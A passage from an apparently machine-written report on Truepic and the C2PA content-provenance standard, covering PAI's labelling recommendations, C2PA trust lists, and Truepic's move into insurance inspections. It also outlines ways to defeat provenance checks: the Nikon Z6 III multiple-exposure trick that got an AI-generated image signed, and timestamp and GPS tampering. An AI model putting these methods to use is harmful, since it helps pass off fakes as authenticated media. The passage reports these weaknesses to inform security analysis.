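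A badge with only the word "authentic" would have the same flaw. A real photograph of a ruined church in Chernihiv could circulate as a picture of Odesa, and the badge would make the false caption more believable. The Project Providence display was better because it gave the time, date, location and source, so viewers could check the caption against the recorded location. Truepic has not always kept the distinction between an authentic photograph and a true caption. Its article on labelling authentic media claimed that credentials show whether media is "genuine", but Ibrahim told the senators that they are not instant indicators of truth or falsehood.

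### PAI's recommendations

Partnership on AI (PAI) drew five recommendations from the November 2024 case studies. Truepic's case study is most relevant to the advice to give "rich, descriptive context" about content, whether or not AI was involved. It also supports the call to standardise what organisations disclose and the visual signals they use, since a signed photograph helps only people who recognise the icon. PAI's call for coordinated user education matches Ibrahim's view that explaining credentials to the public is perhaps a larger challenge than getting companies to adopt them.

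Photographs of damaged buildings offer little guidance on the other two recommendations, on defining which AI edits matter and on combining labels with other measures against harm. Those recommendations are based on the Meta case and the studies of child sexual abuse material. Meta changed its label to "AI info" in response to complaints from its creators.

In their June 2025 summary, Leibowicz and Cardona grouped PAI's advice into seven themes. One is that all media should include context about where it came from, and they recommend provenance "for all content types, including authentic material". This is very close to Truepic's position, but the summary refers to the WITNESS, Google and Adobe cases and not to Truepic's, so Truepic's influence on the wording is uncertain. Under another theme, they recommend contextual disclosures over binary labels and give Content Credentials as an example,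 with the creator and source included as far as privacy allows. Truepic's case also supports that advice, as does Google's warning.

The remaining themes cover staffing and research, media literacy, high-risk content, published policies and consent. On research, Leibowicz and Cardona advise companies to test how people in different regions and demographic groups respond to labels, watermarks and metadata. PAI's summary of the Truepic case includes no such test. It remains unknown whether Ukrainians or foreign audiences who saw the credentials trusted the photographs more than unsigned ones.

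## New rules for who may sign, and Truepic's changing business, 2024 to 2026

A checking tool reports a signed photograph as Trusted only if it recognises the authority that issued the signing certificate. In C2PA's early years, tools relied on an interim list of authorities and certificates. C2PA has since replaced it with an official list, and products must now pass an assessment to get a certificate. The new rules affected Truepic directly because it had built part of its business on being a recognised authority.

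### The official trust list

C2PA created the official list in version 2.0 of its specification, published in January 2024. According to C2PA (2025), the coalition at first maintained this list internally and unofficially.

Version 2.0 also changed who counts as the signer. Previously, a news organisation could sign a video with a certificate in its own name. Truepic explained to its customers that the new version treats only hardware and software tools as creators, so the signature identifies the camera or program that produced the file. Publishers now put their names to their work in an identity assertion, an extra statement that they sign with a second certificate. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, wrote the rules for these assertions.

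The official list became part of C2PA's conformance programme, which had a soft launch in New York in June 2025. Certificate authorities and makers of signing or checking products can apply, and C2PA publishes the names of those that pass. Authorities on the official list may issue working certificates only to products that have passed, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to the ones that check Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The programme has two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one.

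Truepic used to decide which phones and apps could get its certificates. Now C2PA has to approve a product first. In mid-2026, the blogger Sean Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the list of approved authorities.

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026 and no longer adds or updates entries. Certificates from authorities on that list work until they expire. C2PA promises that a file signed while its certificate was valid will "always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". Checking tools may consult both lists but must show users which one a file relies on. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, updated after the freeze, says that the public Verify tool was still using the interim list.

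The freeze does not invalidate a photo that an app signed in 2024 with a certificate from Truepic's authority, which the Verify tool recognised at the time. A tool that still uses the interim list should accept the photo and mark it as signed under the older rules. A tool that has dropped the interim list would rate the photo Valid at best if Truepic's authority is not on the official list. Once the certificate has expired, the photo also needs a trusted timestamp.

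### Truepic's place under the new rules

Truepic described itself as the first company to support version 2.0 of the standard, and in 2024 it helped apply the standard to news. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, was building a list of verified publishers so that impostors could not sign material as the BBC, for example. IPTC launched the first phase at a broadcasting trade show that year. It used Truepic as the certificate authority, and the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada took part in the trial.

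IPTC later added another authority, GlobalSign, and began accepting any organisational certificate that complied with C2PA's rules. This allowed Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions and others to join. By July 2026, IPTC no longer endorsed Truepic for publishers' certificates, and endorsed four other authorities: DigiCert, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo (IPTC, 2026). The change in the standard may be part of the reason, because publishers now need certificates for identity assertions and no longer use their own certificates to sign whole files.

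SSL.com joined the official trust list in September 2025. In its press release *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (18 February 2026), it named Truepic, Digitality Consulting and the video company Vbrick as customers. This looks like a change of approach for Truepic, which had set up its own certificate authority partly to avoid paying an outside one for every certificate. But Truepic could be using SSL.com for some products and its own authority for others.

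If SSL.com has issued working certificates to Truepic, at least one Truepic product must have passed C2PA's assessment. But the press release names no Truepic product and says only that SSL.com's certificates let its customers build the technology into their products. Digitality Consulting and Vbrick have products on IPTC's July 2026 list of conforming tools for newsrooms, and Truepic does not. Its absence is weak evidence that it has no conforming product, since IPTC was listing tools that suit newsrooms and invited readers to suggest others. An entry in the Conformance Explorer, C2PA's public directory of approved authorities and products, would confirm the approval of either Truepic's authority or its software.

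C2PA (2024) named Truepic as a member of C2PA's steering committee in September 2024, and C2PA's *Membership* still did in November 2026. The committee's other members are Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and TikTok. Arm and Intel, which co-founded C2PA with Truepic, have moved to lower membership tiers. PAI is a contributor-tier member.

### The Nikon flaw

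Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack got around it using the multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. He first got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate.

He then tried an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel, Horshack converted the image to Nikon's raw format, inserted the data into a file from a second Z6 III, and used multiple exposure mode to get the image signed. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so a recapture detector like Truepic's would have had no signs of recapture to detect.

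Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had certificates could keep signing photos if their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud. In September, Nikon told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, but the common checking tools ignored revocations by default.

The Z6 III's cryptography worked as designed, but the camera signed an image that its sensor had never recorded. This failure shows the limits of any signature made at capture. It does not test the conformance programme because, according to IPTC, the camera used an older version of the standard.

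### The 2026 security analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard as a whole. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is from the US National Security Agency. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking tools and an early version of the conformance programme. They also used formal methods, which involve describing a protocol mathematically to work out whether an attacker could make the participants reach different conclusions about the same exchange.

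C2PA claims that checkers can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the signature protects. Golaszewski and colleagues added three guarantees that they consider essential: the signer and the checker should agree on the timestamp, approved checking tools should give the same results, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA achieves none of these five guarantees.

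The two claimed guarantees fail mainly when an attacker has a compromised key. Someone who repaints part of a signed photo in an ordinary editor still gets caught. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, so an attacker can keep using a compromised key after its owner has reported the problem. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate behind Horshack's AI image, Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid. Another tool showed it as invalid, and neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

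C2PA left these checks optional to protect privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. The Content Authenticity Initiative also argues that timestamps make online checks unnecessary, because they show that the certificate was valid when the file was signed. That helps if a thief steals a key after the owner has taken the photo, but not in Nikon's case, where the camera signed a fake while its certificate was still valid. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend making the checks mandatory and say that downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which the specification forbids, would protect privacy better.

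They found a separate weakness in the timestamps. The timestamp refers to the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. The checking tools then display the new date without a warning. Such a swap should be fairly easy to notice in Truepic's Rochester photograph, because the signed record has its own capture time and a much later timestamp would fall outside the certificate's 24-hour validity period. If Lens signed a photo offline, with a certificate valid for up to six months, an attacker could choose from a wider range of false dates within that period.

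A photo's recorded location can also be vulnerable to tampering. C2PA lets signers leave parts of a file unprotected so that people can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in such a part, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed it without breaking the signature. An approved checking tool then showed the false location. For photographs of war damage, a false location could be as harmful as a false image. In the Rochester photograph, the coordinates are in the signed manifest, so changing them there would break the signature. But that is one demonstration file from 2022, and other Truepic products may work differently.

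Signed files can also fail verification as they age. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's promise that old files will remain valid therefore depends on the tools and timestamps that support it.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Providing legal evidence was one of the main purposes of Truepic's work in Ukraine. Their examples do not name any Truepic product, so their findings apply to Truepic only where its software depends on the same parts of the standard.

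C2PA has adopted some of the suggestions made by Golaszewski and colleagues. They say that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro brought improvements, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA had not replied to the study on its *News* page by the end of July 2026.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance*, published in July 2026, calls the coalition's assessment "an independent signal that the product correctly implements the standard" and says that products must demonstrate correctness before the coalition lists them. But Golaszewski and colleagues say that approval rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines how the product works or its source code. They recommend independent security audits. These would also answer a long-standing question about Truepic, whose Lens software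 outsiders cannot inspect.

### Signing spreads to phones and platforms

People who wanted to sign a photo at capture used to need an app like Truepic's instead of their phone's usual camera app. Google built Content Credentials into the Pixel 10, so its users don't need a separate app. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the phone brought provenance to millions of people. Sony added signing to a professional video camera, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast.

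OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft also attach Content Credentials to the images their systems generate. TikTok reads the credentials in uploaded files and automatically labels AI content. This labeling turns indirect disclosure into direct disclosure, a step that was missing when Truepic and Revel.ai released their signed deepfake in 2023.

TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools, so it does not show how many items had a C2PA record.

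IPTC hopes that people will eventually take missing C2PA data as a sign that content might not be trustworthy. This goes further than C2PA's cautious "Maybe". It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that, as IPTC acknowledges, many tools and platforms have legitimate reasons to remove the data.

### Insurance, loans and warranty claims

In September 2024, Truepic's *Digital Media Authenticity* page presented C2PA software and virtual inspections side by side. Businesses do the inspections through Truepic Vision, the platform that Ballotpedia uses for candidates' identity documents. A business asks a customer for photos or videos, the customer takes them with Truepic's camera, and the business reviews them.

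Almost all of Truepic's announcements in 2026 are about this second line of work. In February the lender Aqua Finance adopted Vision to verify that projects it had financed were complete. In June Truepic announced an arrangement with the property data company Cotality to offer inspections for home and construction loans. Its inspections also became available in claims software from Verisk, a US insurance data company, and through ISB Global Services, which supplies information to Canadian insurers.

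The most specific figures are for OtterBox, a phone case maker. Truepic (2026) reported in August that it had authenticated images for more than 100,000 OtterBox warranty and protection claims in less than four months, or over 800 a day. In its headline, Truepic said authentication took under a minute. The total shows that companies use the product on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how well the checks work because it counts claims rather than frauds.

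Insurers have reason to be interested. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports that one in three consumers said they would consider digitally altering an image or document to strengthen a claim, and that 76% of insurers said manipulated submissions had become more sophisticated. Verisk sells anti-fraud services and is Truepic's partner, so it benefits from such findings. Consumers who say they would consider fraud may also never commit it.

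This is largely a return to Truepic's original business, since insurers were among its paying customers in 2017. It also avoids several problems Truepic faced with public media. A warranty photo goes straight from the customer to the company that requested it, so no social network can strip the record. The company can rely on Truepic's verdict and does not need to explain an icon to the public.

For the same reason, these services could work without an open standard. It is unclear whether OtterBox's claim photos contain Content Credentials. Truepic no longer features C2PA prominently in its publicity, and none of the 2026 headlines and summaries in its *Newsroom* mentions it. But Truepic has not abandoned the standard, judging by the company's seat on the steering committee and SSL.com's statement about its certificates.

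The Framework doesn't appear in those headlines and summaries either. Truepic's last known public statement on it is Ibrahim's, released with the case study in November 2024. Truepic is not known to have renewed or withdrawn its support since then, and PAI's website still lists the case study.
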